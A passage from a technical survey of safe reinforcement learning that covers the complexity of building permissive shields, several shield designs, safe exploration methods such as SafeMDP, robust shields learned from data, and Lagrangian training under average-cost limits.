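These are the three offers from the earlier budget example, with risk in place of cost. The best table permits the risky actions at sites 2 and 3, which gives a penalty of 10. Permitting only the risky action at site 1 gives a penalty of 11, and permitting it together with either of the others exceeds the threshold. Any Knapsack problem can be turned into a problem of this kind.

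Randomising helps with shields, as it does with policies. Suppose the shield always permits the risky action at site 1, always blocks the one at site 3, and permits the one at site 2 on a random two thirds of visits. The total risk is then exactly 0.06 and the average penalty is 7. Dräger and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard for randomised shields of this kind, although the proof is more delicate. An optimal randomised shield may not exist. In one of their examples, the agent must eventually move on, but blocking "wait" incurs a penalty. Blocking it with any positive probability ensures that the agent moves on, so the penalty can be arbitrarily close to zero but can't be zero.

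The problem is in NP for deterministic tables and in PSPACE for randomised ones. Dräger and colleagues also show that placing the randomised version in a lower class would settle a long-standing question about comparing sums of square roots, so a better bound is probably hard to find.

The problem is NP-hard even if every blocked action carries the same penalty. In another construction, also derived here, a rover starts at a random node of a network with $n$ nodes. At each node it may stop, which is safe, or go on, which wrecks it with probability 0.01 and otherwise takes it to a random neighbouring node. If a table permits going on at $k$ nodes and no two of them are linked, the rover has to stop after one move, and the worst-case risk is exactly $0.01k/n$. If two of them are linked, the rover may be able to go on twice, so the risk is higher. With the threshold at $0.01k/n$, a table that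 permits going on at $k$ or more nodes therefore exists if and only if the network has $k$ nodes with no links between them. The remaining nodes then form a vertex cover, so deciding whether such a table exists is NP-hard. Each pair of linked nodes is a *conflict set*, a set of actions that the shield may permit separately but not together.

### Mixed-integer programs

In practice, designers can find the best deterministic table with a mixed-integer linear program. Let $y(s,a)$ be 1 if the table permits action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if not, let $w(s,a)$ be the penalty for blocking it, and let $x_s$ be an upper bound on the risk from state $s$. For a threshold $\varepsilon$ and a set $B$ of bad states, the program is

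$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{s,a}w(s,a)\,\big(1-y(s,a)\big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_s\ge\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{s'}-\big(1-y(s,a)\big)\quad\text{for every } s\notin B \text{ and every } a,\\
& x_s=1\ \text{for } s\in B,\qquad x_{s_0}\le\varepsilon,\\
& \sum_a y(s,a)\ge 1,\qquad y(s,a)\in\{0,1\},\qquad 0\le x_s\le 1.
\end{aligned}$$

If the table permits an action, the first constraint makes $x_s$ at least as large as the risk after taking that action. If the table blocks the action, the right-hand side is at most 0 and the constraint has no effect. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring each $y(s,a)$ to be 0 or 1, since everything else is linear.

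Solvers for such programs find better and better solutions as they run. Dräger and colleagues point out that a designer can stop early and use the best table found so far, which still meets the safety requirement but may block more actions than necessary.

*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) extends the method to models that give only a range for each transition probability. It maximises the number of permitted actions, subject to the requirement holding for every model within the ranges. In a small example, a robot has to reach its goal with probability at least 0.65, using either a fast action once or a more careful one twice. The table can permit only the fast action if each probability may be off by up to 0.1, but it can permit both if the error is at most 0.05.

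Huynh and colleagues write the worst case in two ways. The first adds a constraint for each extreme choice of probabilities, so the number of constraints can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states. The second uses linear-programming duality to replace these constraints with extra variables, and its size grows linearly with the number of transitions. In an aircraft collision problem with 640 states, the first version had 2.8 million constraints and took 145 seconds, while the second had about 60,000 and took 4.3 seconds. The first version was usually faster when actions had few possible outcomes.

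The number of states predicted the running time poorly. The table below gives results for the first version, which Huynh and colleagues ran on a laptop.

| Problem | States | State-action pairs | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle navigation, small | 279 | 727 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle navigation, medium | 411 | 1,099 | 46.3 |
| Vehicle navigation, large | 567 | 1,543 | 2,564.7 |
| Obstacle navigation | 113,036 | 113,124 | 3.2 |

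Doubling the number of states in the vehicle problem made it about 4,000 times slower to solve. The obstacle problem was easy despite its size because it has only 88 more actions than states, so almost every state has only one action. Across all the problems, the tables permitted between 67 and nearly 100 per cent of the actions in states with a choice. A single policy permitted 24 to 50 per cent, but this is a low baseline because a policy permits only one action per state.

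### Sets of states that a policy rarely leaves

A designer who already has a fixed policy may want a short list of states to inspect closely, chosen so that the agent rarely leaves them. Finding the best list of a given length is still NP-hard. Suppose the earlier social network has $m$ friendships. A run picks a first person with probability proportional to their number of friends, then picks one of that person's friends at random, so it is equally likely to follow each friendship. A list of $k$ people contains at most $k(k-1)/2$ friendships, and reaches that number only if they are all friends with each other. The run therefore stays within some list of $k$ people with probability $k(k-1)/(2m)$ if and only if the network has $k$ mutual friends, and 3SAT reduces to deciding whether it does.

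Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2023), who call such a list a *SafeZone*, give an approximation algorithm that uses sampled runs. If some list of $k$ states has an escape probability of $\rho$, the algorithm finds one with at most about $2k$ states and an escape probability of at most about $2\rho$. The states on the list are only the ones where the agent spends its time, so some of them may be harmful.

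### Delta-shields

Instead of looking for the best table, a designer can use a simple rule for each action. Let $x_s$ now be the lowest achievable probability of disaster from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{s'}$ be the lowest achievable probability after taking action $a$. A *delta-shield* permits the action if

$$\delta\,Q(s,a)\le x_s.$$

This δ is a parameter between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the δ in "δ-safe policies". At δ = 0.5, an action is permitted if its risk is at most twice the lowest achievable risk. The rule is quick to check, but it gives no guarantee for the whole run because small increases in risk can add up.

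An MDP from Heck and colleagues illustrates the problem. It can be described as a rover's route with two forks. At each fork, the rover can take a risk-free detour or a short cut that wrecks it with probability 0.1. The last stretch adds an unavoidable 0.1 probability of a wreck. The threshold for the total risk is 0.2. Taking both detours gives the lowest achievable risk, 0.1. One short cut raises the risk to $0.1+0.9\times 0.1=0.19$, and two raise it to 0.271, so the rover may take either short cut but not both.

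No value of δ gives this result. At each fork, the short cut raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19. The shield permits both short cuts with δ = 0.5 and blocks both with δ = 0.6. If the lowest achievable risk is zero, the rule blocks every action with any risk, as the classical shield does. An *additive* delta-shield avoids this by limiting the absolute increase in risk, but it doesn't track the total either.

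### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues propose two shields that do keep a running total. The two shields differ in what they assume about the parts of the environment that the current run doesn't visit.

The *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent takes the least risky actions there. Let $h_k$ be the history up to step $k$, and let $Q(S_k,d_k)$ be the average of $Q(S_k,a)$ over the action probabilities $d_k$. The risk incurred up to step $t$ is

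$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q(S_k,d_k)-x_{S_k}\big).$$

The shield permits a choice if this sum is at most $\varepsilon-x_{s_0}$, the difference between the threshold and the lowest achievable risk. On the rover's route, this difference is 0.1. The first shortcut adds 0.09 to the sum. The second would add another $0.9\times 0.09=0.081$, so the shield blocks it.

The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent takes the most dangerous actions everywhere else. It permits risky actions only after the agent's safer choices have brought the worst-case risk below the threshold. On the rover's route, the worst-case risk starts at 0.271, so the shield blocks the first short cut. The detour lowers this risk to 0.19, and the shield then permits the second short cut. The table shows the risk that remains under each shield.

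| Rover's plan | No shield | Delta-shield, δ = 0.5 | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, then detour | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Short cut, then detour | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Detour, then short cut | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Short cut, then short cut | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The optimistic shield does well on this route because every run that survives passes both forks. It fails in the two-site example, where the fatal action at either site adds exactly 0.5 to the sum. The threshold allows this, so the shield permits the fatal action at both sites and disaster is certain. Heck and colleagues prove that this shield permits every safe policy, but it guarantees only that some safe policy could have made the choices seen in the current run. Their conclusion lists it among the shields that guarantee safety, which contradicts their theorem and the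 "unsafe" label in their results.

The pessimistic shield guarantees the threshold, but it blocks the fatal action at both sites, even though permitting it at one of them would be safe.

### Saturated shields

*Saturated shields* lie between these two. They guarantee the threshold but can't permit any further policy without breaking that guarantee. The two-site example has infinitely many because, for any $p$ between 0 and 1, a shield can permit the fatal action with probability at most $p$ at site 1 and at most $1-p$ at site 2, so the total risk is at most $0.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5$. None is more permissive than the others, because each permits policies that the others block.

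Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. They approach one step by step, using a log of the choices that an agent has proposed:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the least risky actions.
2. Take the next choice from the log, together with the history that led to it.
3. Compute the highest risk that any agent could reach if the shield also permitted this choice after this history.
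4. If that risk is within the threshold, permit the choice. Otherwise keep blocking it.

Every shield in this sequence is safe, and each step takes polynomial time. This is consistent with the NP-hardness of finding the most permissive table, because the final shield depends on the order of the log and may not be the most permissive. In the three-site example, if the risky action at site 1 comes first, the shield permits it and then cannot also permit either of the others, which gives a penalty of 11 when 10 was possible.

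The shield can also start without a log and learn which choices to permit while it is in use. It then blocks each new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next run on. Updating the shield during a run would be unsafe. In the two-site example, a new shield updated this way would permit the fatal action at whichever site the run reached, because it would not yet have permitted the action at the other site.

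### How much the shields block in practice

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem in which a battery runs down, and two drone-delivery problems. They used a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acts at random. The table shows results for the greedy agent with a threshold of 0.2. Each entry after the third column gives the probability of disaster, followed by the share of proposed actions that the shield permitted. The last column is for a shield built from a log of one million steps.

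| Problem | States | No shield | Classical | Additive delta | Optimistic | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 0.125 | 0.000, 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 100% | 0.125, 97% |
| Power management | 797 | 0.479 | 0.000, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.165, 100% | 0.097, 91% |
| Drone, small | 1,859 | 0.240 | 0.000, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.242, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Drone, large | about 87,000 | 0.912 | 0.000, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.586, 97% | 0.200, 74% |

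In the corridor, the greedy agent met the threshold without a shield, but the classical shield still overrode 98 per cent of its actions. The pessimistic shield blocked almost the same actions as the classical one in every test, so its better theoretical guarantee made no practical difference.

The additive delta-shield gave inconsistent results. In two of the four problems, it permitted every action and the agent exceeded the threshold. In the large drone problem, it kept the agent within the threshold and permitted more than the shield built from a log, but nobody could have known this without checking the result.

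The risk of 0.165 reported for the optimistic shield in the power-management problem is probably too low. The shield permitted practically every action, so the risk should be close to the unshielded agent's 0.479. Heck and colleagues calculated most of the other figures exactly, but they estimated those for optimistic shields from simulated runs of 50 steps, which would miss later disasters.

The shield that starts without a log did nearly as well as the one built from a log, permitting 73 rather than 74 per cent in the large drone problem. A shield without memory, which permits or blocks a choice in a state regardless of the history, permitted slightly more in the power-management problem (92 per cent) but only 24 per cent in the small drone problem and 16 per cent in the large one.

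The extra computation was modest. The classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 proposals per second, and the shield that learns during use handled 700 to 1,800, including simulation time. No shield needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. In most problems, 40,000 steps of experience were enough to get close to the final share of permitted actions. But all four problems have a policy with no risk, so the tests don't show how the shields compare when some risk is unavoidable.

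### Giving the agent a risk budget

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that see only the choices along the current run. A designer can get around it by requiring the agent to declare in advance how much risk it will take in each branch. The state then becomes a pair $(s,b)$, where $b$ is the remaining risk budget. At each step the agent proposes action probabilities $d(a)$ and a budget $b_{a,s'}$ for every possible next state, and the shield accepts the proposal if

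$$\sum_a d(a)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{a,s'}\le b\qquad\text{and}\qquad b_{a,s'}\ge x_{s'}\ \text{for every possible next state } s'.$$

A bad state has $x_{s'}=1$, so the agent must set aside a budget of 1 for it. If every proposal passes, the probability of reaching a bad state within one step is therefore at most $b$. By induction on the number of steps, using the budgets of the next states, the total risk never exceeds the initial budget. The agent always has a permitted choice, because it can take the least risky action and give each next state a budget equal to its lowest achievable risk.

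Conversely, every safe policy passes the shield if the agent declares its true risk in each branch. In the two-site example, the budgets for the sites can total at most 1. An agent following policy B declares 1 for site 1 and 0 for site 2, and an agent following policy C declares the reverse. Policy D would need 1 for both, so the shield rejects it before the run reaches either site.

However, the budgets make the agent's problem larger. An action with 20 possible outcomes now also requires 20 budgets, so an agent that only proposes actions, like the ones in Heck and colleagues' tests, can't use such a shield without changes. Adding the budget to the state also enlarges the planner's table. Rounding budgets cautiously limits this growth but makes the planner reject some policies that are only just safe.

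ProSh, a learning algorithm from 2025, avoids the large table by using neural networks. It adds a risk budget to the state of a constrained MDP and adjusts the agent's action probabilities so that the expected cost stays within the budget. It has no model from which to compute the lowest achievable cost, so it learns an estimate. Its guarantee is weaker than that of a shield with a known model, because the expected cost can exceed the limit by an amount that depends on the estimate's error.

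## Exploring an unknown environment without leaving the safe set

A shield needs a model of the environment to guarantee safety, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not have one. The agent may have too little data to tell which actions are safe, and finding a safe policy from what it does know may also be NP-hard. A proof that P equals NP could remove the computational obstacle, but the agent could still lack the data it needs.

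### A limit that computing power can't remove

Suppose a rover starts at a fork and must go left or right. One road ends in a crater, and nothing at the fork shows which. A rover that goes left with probability $p$ reaches the crater with probability $p$ if it is on the left and $1-p$ if it is on the right. The larger of these is at least 0.5 for every $p$, so no policy is safe in both cases, even though planning is trivial with only two actions to compare.

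Trial and error doesn't solve this problem if a single failure is fatal. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an action fails less than 1 per cent of the time, the rover needs 299 trials without a failure, because $0.99^{299}\approx 0.05$. If the true risk is 1 per cent, it has a 95 per cent chance of failing before it completes them.

An agent that can survive unsafe actions can learn from them which actions to avoid. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) gives an algorithm that identifies the unsafe actions after a finite expected number of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) proposes exploring aggressively at first so that later episodes are safer. When costs are linear in known features, the method's total constraint violation over $K$ episodes grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt K$, and the paper proves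 a lower bound that grows at the same rate. These methods suit a simulator or a robot that is cheap to repair, but not a rover beside a crater, where one unsafe action could destroy it.

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) study an agent that must keep its expected cost within a limit. The agent starts with one policy whose expected cost is known and strictly below the limit, and follows that policy until it has enough data to consider others. From then on, it estimates costs pessimistically and rewards optimistically, and picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. With high probability, every policy it uses meets the limit.

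Liu and colleagues bound the *regret*, which here means the total expected reward that the agent loses over all $K$ episodes compared with the best safe policy. The main term of their bound is proportional to $\sqrt K$, so the average loss per episode tends to zero as $K$ grows. The main term is also inversely proportional to the margin between the limit and the known policy's cost. With a limit of 10, it is five times as large for a known policy that costs 9 as for one that costs 5.

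If the agent knows only that such a policy exists and what its cost is, Liu and colleagues can no longer guarantee zero violations. Their second algorithm keeps the total excess cost below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of episodes. Cautious episodes can offset unsafe ones in this total, so the guarantee doesn't bound how many episodes exceed the limit. Both algorithms plan quickly, one by linear programming and the other by working backwards from the last step, so the difference between their guarantees comes from what the agent knows at the start.

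*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also relies on a known safe policy. The agent explores freely until its uncertainty about the model becomes too large, then switches to that policy.

### How SafeMDP expands a safe set

The agent may start with a small set of safe states instead of a safe policy. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, introduced SafeMDP, a method that gradually enlarges such a set. Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value $g(s)$, and the agent may visit only states where this value is at least a threshold $h$. The agent knows where each action leads and can take noisy measurements of its current state's safety value.

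The agent predicts the safety values of unvisited states with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Given the measurements so far, the process provides a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for every state, with smaller standard deviations near measured states. The interval $\mu(s)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$ gives lower and upper bounds on the safety value, where $\beta$ sets the level of caution.

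Each round of SafeMDP goes as follows:

1. Classify a state $s$ as safe if the current safe set contains a state $s'$ whose lower bound $l(s')$ satisfies $l(s')-L\,\mathrm{dist}(s,s')\ge h$. Here $L$ is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance.
2. Keep only the states that the agent can reach in one move from the current safe set and from which it can return to that set, in any number of moves, through states classified as safe.
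3. Find the states in the new set where a favourable measurement would let the agent classify more states as safe.
4. Go to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, take a measurement and update the Gaussian process.

The agent stops when step 3 finds no states, or finds only states whose safety values the agent already knows to within a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0 and the safety value changes by at most 0.3 per metre. If the lower bound at the rover's starting square is 0.8, a square 2 metres away has a safety value of at least 0.2, so the rover can classify it as safe without visiting it. A square 3 metres away could have a value of −0.1, so the rover cannot yet classify it as safe. If the rover then takes a measurement at 2 metres and gets a lower bound of 0.7, it can classify squares up to 4 metres from its start as safe.

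Both conditions in step 2 are necessary. A flat plateau may be safe to stand on, but the rover can't reach it safely if every way up is too steep. A crater floor may also be flat, but the rover would have no safe way out if the walls were too steep to climb.

### What SafeMDP assumes and guarantees

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, for suitable values of $L$ and $\beta$, two guarantees hold jointly with probability at least $1-\delta$. The agent never visits an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements its safe set contains every state that any method could classify as safe from the same start with accuracy $\varepsilon$. The number of measurements needed grows with the size of the safely reachable region and at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem doesn't cover safe states that the agent could reach only by passing through unsafe ones.

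Planning is easy here for two reasons. First, transitions are known and deterministic, so finding a way back only requires searching for a path in a known graph. Second, the method doesn't involve trading one risk against another. In the bridge problem, the planner had to choose which bridges to risk so that the total risk stayed within the limit. SafeMDP would exclude a bridge until it had shown, with high confidence, that the bridge was safe. The combined risk of the states on a route then needs no separate check, much as the actions that survive the deletion procedure can be combined freely.

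The assumption that safety values are smooth deals with the statistical obstacle. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration without any prior knowledge "an impossible task", for example when the safety value jumps. At the fork, measurements on one road can't reveal a sudden drop on the other. The rover would have the same problem on ice, where firm ground may end at a crevasse. The guarantee fails if the designer sets $L$ too low, but if $L$ is too high, the rover may never leave its first square. In the example above, a value of 1 per metre would rule out even the neighbouring square.

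Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on the same part of Mars where Moldovan and Abbeel had tested their two-step method. The new test covered an area of 120 by 70 metres, divided into 1-metre squares instead of the earlier 20-metre squares. Turchetta's team assumed the rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees and set the safety threshold at 25 degrees. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until it first attempted an unsafe action.

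| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | safely explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Without step 3 | safe, but explored only a small part of the area |
| Without the check for a way back | soon got stuck |
| Without the safety threshold | crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random actions | attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The rover test used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. The theorem sets $\beta=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ bounds the complexity of the safety function and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can provide. With $t=100$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma_t=1$, the interval extends more than 360 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The test used $\beta=2$, or about 1.4 standard deviations, which aims at safety in each round separately rather than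 over the whole run. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safe behaviour and good coverage, which would be difficult on terrain that nobody has mapped. The result shows that the method can work with narrow intervals on one piece of terrain, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Hard constraints when transitions are random

If an action can have several outcomes, the agent has to make sure all of them are safe. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) studies an agent that must keep the cost of every transition within a limit. The agent doesn't know the costs or the transition probabilities, but it knows which next states are possible after each action, and it starts with one safe policy whose costs it knows.

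Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step and permits an action only if it meets two conditions:

- The upper confidence bound on the cost is within the limit for every possible next state.
- Every possible next state still has a permitted action.

This is the deletion procedure for a known model, with pessimistic cost estimates instead of a list of bad states. The agent takes the permitted action with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. The estimate includes bonuses for uncertain transitions at the current step and at other steps, because uncertainty about a later state can prevent the agent from using a good action now.

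The agent can judge transitions it hasn't tried because costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of $m$ known features. Measuring one transition therefore provides information about others, as smoothness does in SafeMDP. With high probability, the agent satisfies the constraint at every step of every episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most

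$$\frac{m\,H^3\sqrt{mK}}{\Delta},$$

where the margin $\Delta$ is the cost limit, minus the highest cost of a step under the known policy, minus a bound on how much the cost of one action can vary with its outcome. Going from 100 to 10,000 episodes reduces the bound on the average loss per episode by a factor of 10.

Shi and colleagues also prove that every safe algorithm has a regret of at least

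$$\max\left\{\frac{mH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt 2},\ \frac{H}{24\,\Delta^2}\right\}$$

in the worst case, if $K$ is large enough. A small margin is therefore costly for any safe algorithm. However, the term with $\Delta$ in this lower bound doesn't grow with $K$, so it remains open whether the factor $1/\Delta$ in the upper bound is necessary over long periods.

No safe algorithm can have sublinear regret without knowing which next states are possible. Shi and colleagues explain that if the agent wrongly believes an action may lead to an unsafe state, it never takes that action, even if it is the best one. The agent may also end up in an unsafe state because it overlooked that the state was possible.

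Suppose that in each of $K$ episodes a rover can either wait, which is safe and earns nothing, or take an untried road. In one model, the road is safe and earns a reward of 1. In the other, each trip has a probability of 0.5 of ending fatally in a crater. If the rover must stay safe with probability at least 0.95 in both models, then in the model with the crater it can ever try the road with probability at most 0.1. Until it tries the road, it sees the same things in both models, so the same limit applies when the road is safe. In that case, the rover never takes the road with probability at least 0.9, and its expected regret is at least $0.9K$. If it knew in advance that the road was safe, it could use the road from the first episode.

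Shi and colleagues need two further assumptions, which exclude problems like the fork. The first, *star convexity*, roughly means that the agent can choose any action between a known safe one and an untried one. A driver can test a higher speed gradually, but the fork has no action between left and right. The second is that similar safe actions have similar rewards and lead to similar situations later. Without it, an agent could learn that an action very close to the best one is safe and still earn much less than the best action would.

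### From counts to intervals

An agent with enough data doesn't have to know the transition probabilities in advance. Three papers from 2026 build shields from counts of how often each action led to each next state. The counts give a confidence interval for each transition probability, and these intervals form an interval MDP. Because the intervals are rectangular, a planner can compute the worst-case risk quickly. If every interval contains the true probability, the true risk is no higher than the computed one, and the shield is valid on the true model.

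Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. For an action with $N$ observations, each interval extends from the estimated probability by

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

on either side, where $\delta_T$ is the permitted probability that this interval is wrong. To get the intended confidence in the whole model, they divide the total permitted error equally among the transitions. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use Clopper-Pearson intervals instead, which come from the exact binomial distribution and can be much narrower for rare events.

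For example, suppose a model has 1,000 transitions, and the designer wants all the intervals to be correct together with probability at least 0.9. Each interval may then be wrong with probability 0.0001. If 2 per cent of a rover's attempts at a climb have ended in a crash, the upper bounds on the probability of a crash are as follows:

| Attempts | Crashes | Upper bound, Hoeffding | Upper bound, Clopper-Pearson |
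|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.243 | 0.138 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.090 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.042 | 0.026 |

If the designer accepts a risk of 0.05, the data from 1,000 attempts are enough for the designer to permit the climb using the Clopper-Pearson bound, but not using Hoeffding's. With either bound, collecting the data first requires accepting real crashes or producing them in a simulator.

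Counts alone can't show that a transition is impossible. Galesloot and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows which transitions exist. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also allow the weaker assumption that every existing transition has at least some known minimum probability. If this minimum is 0.05 and an action has always led to the same state, 194 observations are enough to rule out any other outcome at the confidence level in the example. With a minimum of 0.001, the rover needs about 9,900.

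### Shields from a fixed dataset or a simulator

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset before it acts. Galesloot and colleagues start with data from an existing policy. Their shield permits an action if the agent could still keep its worst-case risk below a threshold after taking it. An improved policy chooses among the permitted actions. Where data are scarce, it copies the existing policy, adjusted to obey the shield.

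The guarantee applies to each permitted action, not to the whole run, because the shield doesn't count the risk the agent has already taken. With a threshold of 0.05, it could let the rover take the earlier short cut on every round trip, at a risk of 0.01 each time. After 100 trips, the total risk would be 0.63.

Galesloot and colleagues compared methods with and without the shield on four problems, with 1,000 repetitions each. They set the confidence in the whole model at 90 per cent. The problems ranged from a boat on a river above a waterfall, with 26 states, to a version of Pacman with about 118,000. The shield raised average reward most when there was little data, and both versions performed similarly with large datasets. In Pacman, the average of the ten worst runs with a shield was better than the average of all runs without one, at every dataset size.

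On a frozen lake with holes, policies learned from small datasets didn't reach the goal with or without the shield. The shielded ones almost always avoided the holes, while the unshielded ones included unsafe actions. In randomly generated problems with little data, even the shielded policies had slightly negative average rewards, which means they sometimes reached unsafe states. Galesloot and colleagues judged safety by the sign of the reward, but a policy with a positive average can still reach unsafe states, so these results are weaker evidence about safety than about reward.

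Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the risk of the whole run. Their shield works like the risk-budget shield for a known model, except that it checks the worst-case average of the budgets the agent declares. They prove that every policy the shield accepts is safe for all models within the intervals. If the shield uses the exact worst-case risks, it also doesn't reduce the best reward a safe policy can achieve.

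They tested the shield on two variants each of Pacman, a media-streaming problem and a grid world with bombs, with 95 per cent confidence in the learned model. A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The robust shield met the required safety level whenever one could be built, and as the number of samples grew, its rewards approached those of a shield that used the true model. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards, but it frequently missed the required safety level with small and medium samples.

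With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no policy could meet the requirement in the worst case, so there was no robust shield to test. This happened in the slippery variant of Pacman, for example. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, with three random seeds. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, the failure probability could still be 6 per cent, so the evidence for high levels of safety comes mainly from the proof.

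### Learning the shield while exploring

Without earlier data or a simulator that can start from any state, the agent has to collect data while exposed to the risk. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the shield during training. Their agent knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. It starts with no data and recomputes the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

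At first, the intervals are so wide that almost every action looks unsafe. The shield then permits the actions whose estimated risk is close to the lowest available, even if this risk is above the threshold. A cautious shield also doesn't distinguish actions known to be dangerous from actions the agent has hardly tried. If it blocked both for good, the agent would never collect the data needed to permit the second kind, even when they are harmless.

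Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and pick a random action on 5 per cent of steps. Over 100 steps, the agent has a 99.4 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Violations during training thus result from the design and can happen even after the model has become accurate. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted the random actions to permitted ones, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five test problems.

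They repeated each configuration 100 times and calculated the risk of the final policies exactly. The default shield was designed to keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5 per cent.

| Problem | States | Unsafe episodes under the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another aircraft | 1,665 | 8.3% |
| Passing a stationary predator | 400 | about 4.5% |
| Reaching goals among sinkholes | 400 | about 3.7% |
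| Choosing between two roads | 202 | 0.0% |
| Visiting checkpoints near a gravity well | 2,000 | about 4.0% |

Without a shield, the final policies were unsafe in 40.1 per cent of episodes in the two-road problem and 99.2 per cent in the gravity problem, although the agent received a penalty for every violation. In most of the problems, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield that used the true probabilities from the start.

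The aircraft result exceeds the 5 per cent threshold, even though the shield used the pessimistic end of its intervals. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early and keeps using it, which narrows the intervals along that route. The route then looks safer than alternatives with little data, so the shield keeps the agent on it. These results also rely on a method of updating intervals that has no statistical guarantee. Hoeffding intervals have one, but they needed more data and sometimes remained too wide to be useful.

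The number of steps that the shield looks ahead had a large effect:

| Steps ahead | Two roads, unsafe episodes | Gravity well, unsafe episodes | Gravity well, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In the two-road problem, the agent commits to a road for 100 steps. A shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let it take the dangerous road.

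Updating the shield more often made the agent safer in the gravity problem but less safe in the aircraft problem. In the gravity problem, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 8.2 per cent to zero, but the average reward fell from 12.92 to −2.32. In the aircraft problem, the same change raised the share of unsafe episodes from 7.0 to 12.9 per cent.

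## Training neural policies under average-cost limits

A shield looks up the current state in a table, and SafeMDP keeps a list of the states it has classified as safe. Neither method works for a robot that observes its surroundings through a camera. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are more than $10^{29,000}$ possible images. Practitioners therefore train a neural network to compute an action from each observation, and limit the expected cost, which they can estimate from sample runs. This approach does not ensure safety during training, since the agent learns from its violations, or in each run, since the limit applies only to the average. Practitioners also usually have no proof that the trained network meets even the average limit.

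### Reward minus a price for cost

Let $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ be the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$, and let $d$ be the cost limit. The most common approach combines them in one formula, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(V_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier $\lambda$ as "a learned price of constraint violation". Training repeats three steps:

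1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost $\hat C$.
2. Adjust the network's weights to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning without a constraint.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat C-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises if the cost was above the limit and falls if it was below.

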